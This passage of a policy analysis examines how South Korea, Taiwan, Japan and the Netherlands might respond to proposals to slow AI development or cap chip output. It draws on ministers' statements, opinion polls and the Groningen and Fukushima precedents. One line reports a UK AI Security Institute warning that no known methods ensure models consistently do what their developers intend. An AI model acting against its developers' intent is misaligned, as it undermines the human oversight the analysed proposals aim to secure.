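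The National AI Strategy Committee took the same line at a seminar on 1 October. It wants South Korea to be one of the world's top three AI powers and to build up its own testing and control of AI even faster than its models (박 (2026), *국가AI전략위 “AI 속도조절 없다”…역량 키우며 검증·통제 강화 제안*). The chief executive of Upstage, a Korean AI company, argued at the seminar that Korea should acquire AI that can improve itself before it considers slowing down (inews24's *하정우 부위원장 "안전한 프론티어 AI 역량 확보는 선택 아닌 필수"* (2026)).

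Bae was arguing against slowing down while others moved ahead. A cap that bound the United States and China would partly meet his objection, because their lead over South Korea would grow more slowly. But it would also preserve that lead, and it would restrict memory chips, where South Korea is already ahead.

In September, two Korea University professors disagreed in inews24's *美서 불붙인 'AI 감속론'* (2026) about how an AI slowdown would affect chip demand. Lee Seong-yeob thought weaker competition among AI companies could reduce demand for GPUs and so for HBM. Choi Byung-ho thought a slowdown might increase HBM sales because safety research would need even more computing. If Choi is right, Seoul could one day endorse slower AI development and still have reason to oppose a cap on chip output.

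Taiwan treated the call to slow down mainly as a question about its exports. Its cabinet replied on 17 September, according to 謝. A spokeswoman cited Premier Cho Jung-tai's remark that computing power is national power, and said the government would keep building its AI projects to protect Taiwan's place in the supply chain. She added that the government took AI governance seriously. The economics ministry said that customer demand was still strong.

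Japan does not seem to have answered Amodei directly. At the UN in September, Takaichi pointed to the Hiroshima AI Process, a set of voluntary principles that Japan helped launch in 2023, and offered to host an AI summit (Jahangir and Hendrix, *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*, 2026). In his own speech, South Korea's President Lee proposed wider access to the benefits of AI. In November, Japan joined the United States, Britain and others in an effort to secure the AI supply chain (*Japan, U.S., Britain, Others to Boost AI Supply Chain Security*, 2026).

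The next test is the "Manchester Compact", which British Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed on 30 November. Under it, governments would agree that humans must be able to intervene in advanced AI, and would support incident reporting and independent checks (EconoTimes, *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center*, 2026). The day before, Britain's AI Security Institute had warned him that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently does what its developers intend (Faisal, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, 2026).

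None of the four seems to have replied in the first few days. Britain wants to pursue the compact through the G20, which includes Japan and South Korea. The Netherlands would have to rely on the EU's seat or an invitation, and Taiwan would have neither. All four could probably accept Burnham's points, since those points would not reduce chip sales. But in September G20 ministers supported an American push against creating new AI regulators (TechRepublic, *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators*), so even this modest text may meet resistance.

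### What the public thinks

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, surveyed 28,333 adults in 25 countries between January and April 2025. It asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. In South Korea, 16% were more concerned than excited, the lowest share of any country surveyed, compared with 50% in the United States and a median of 34%. Pew also polled Japan and the Netherlands, but not Taiwan.

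The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries in late 2024 and early 2025, again including the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan but not Taiwan. Across all the countries, 70% thought AI needed regulation.

Neither survey asked about slowing AI or limiting chips. Most polls on those questions are American or British. In an autumn 2025 poll for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, 64% of 2,000 Americans said that superhuman AI should not be built until it is proven safe, or should never be built. They did not have to weigh this against their country's main export. A Korean or Taiwanese poll would need to mention the cost to chip exports, and would probably find much less support.

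All these polls also predate the incidents and warnings of 2026, which may have changed people's minds. If South Korean opinion hasn't changed since early 2025, Lee would gain few votes by presenting a cap as protection from AI.

### How much a signature reveals

A public statement is evidence that a government would accept a cap only if governments that would accept one make that statement more often than governments that would refuse. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 out of 100 governments in this position would accept a cap. If 18 of those 20 and 60 of the other 80 would sign a statement on safety testing, a signature raises the chance of acceptance only from 20% to 23% (18 in 78). If 6 of the 20 and 48 of the 80 would publicly refuse to slow AI, a refusal lowers the chance from 20% to 11% (6 in 54).

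By this reasoning, Jetten's signatures are weak evidence that the Dutch would accept a cap, and the Korean and Taiwanese statements are somewhat stronger evidence that South Korea and Taiwan would not. Neither is conclusive, because the ministers were responding to a proposal about AI companies at a time when no treaty was being offered.

Support for testing can also serve a state's own interests. Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, argues that because nobody can fully inspect how advanced models work, the countries that certify and audit them gain influence. Tran includes South Korea among the states that can benefit this way, partly by delaying firm commitments and dealing with both superpowers. Seoul's enthusiasm for verification fits that account, since verification would give South Korea a role in AI governance, while a cap would reduce its chip sales.

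### Losses accepted for safety

None of the four governments seems to have given up significant income because it feared severe harm from AI. The chip controls on China reduced sales somewhat, but governments justified them by concerns about who would use the chips. South Korea's National Assembly ended the official status of AI textbooks in August 2025, after publishers had spent heavily on them, but critics had worried about screen time, pupils' data and whether the books worked.

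Two of the four governments have accepted large economic losses over other technologies. After the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011, Japan's reactors went offline one by one, and from September 2013 none ran for almost two years. The extra imported fuel cost about 3.6 trillion yen in fiscal 2013, roughly 0.7% of GDP.

The Dutch case resembles a cap more closely, because the government limited the yearly output of a very profitable industry. Gas extraction at Groningen was causing earthquakes, and one in August 2012 damaged many houses. In January 2013 the state's mining regulator advised cutting production as fast and as far as realistically possible. The economy minister ordered more research instead, and output that year rose to about 54 billion cubic metres, the most in decades. The state was then earning around €15 billion a year from gas, more than 2% of GDP.

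The government set the first limit in January 2014, at 42.5 billion cubic metres for the year. It lowered the limit repeatedly and stopped production in October 2023, although much gas remained. Earlier that year, a parliamentary inquiry had concluded that the state and the gas companies had put money before residents' safety.

The cap on Groningen gas shows that a Dutch government can limit an industry about as valuable to it as ASML, and keep the limit for years. But the government acted only after its citizens' walls had cracked, and even then it took 17 months. Japan also closed its reactors after the Fukushima disaster. In both cases, stopping removed the danger to the people who bore the cost, whereas a chip state that stopped alone would still face AI built elsewhere. MIRI wants governments to act before the first disaster because it doubts that anyone would survive to learn from it.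 Neither Groningen nor Fukushima is a precedent for giving up so much income because of a forecast.
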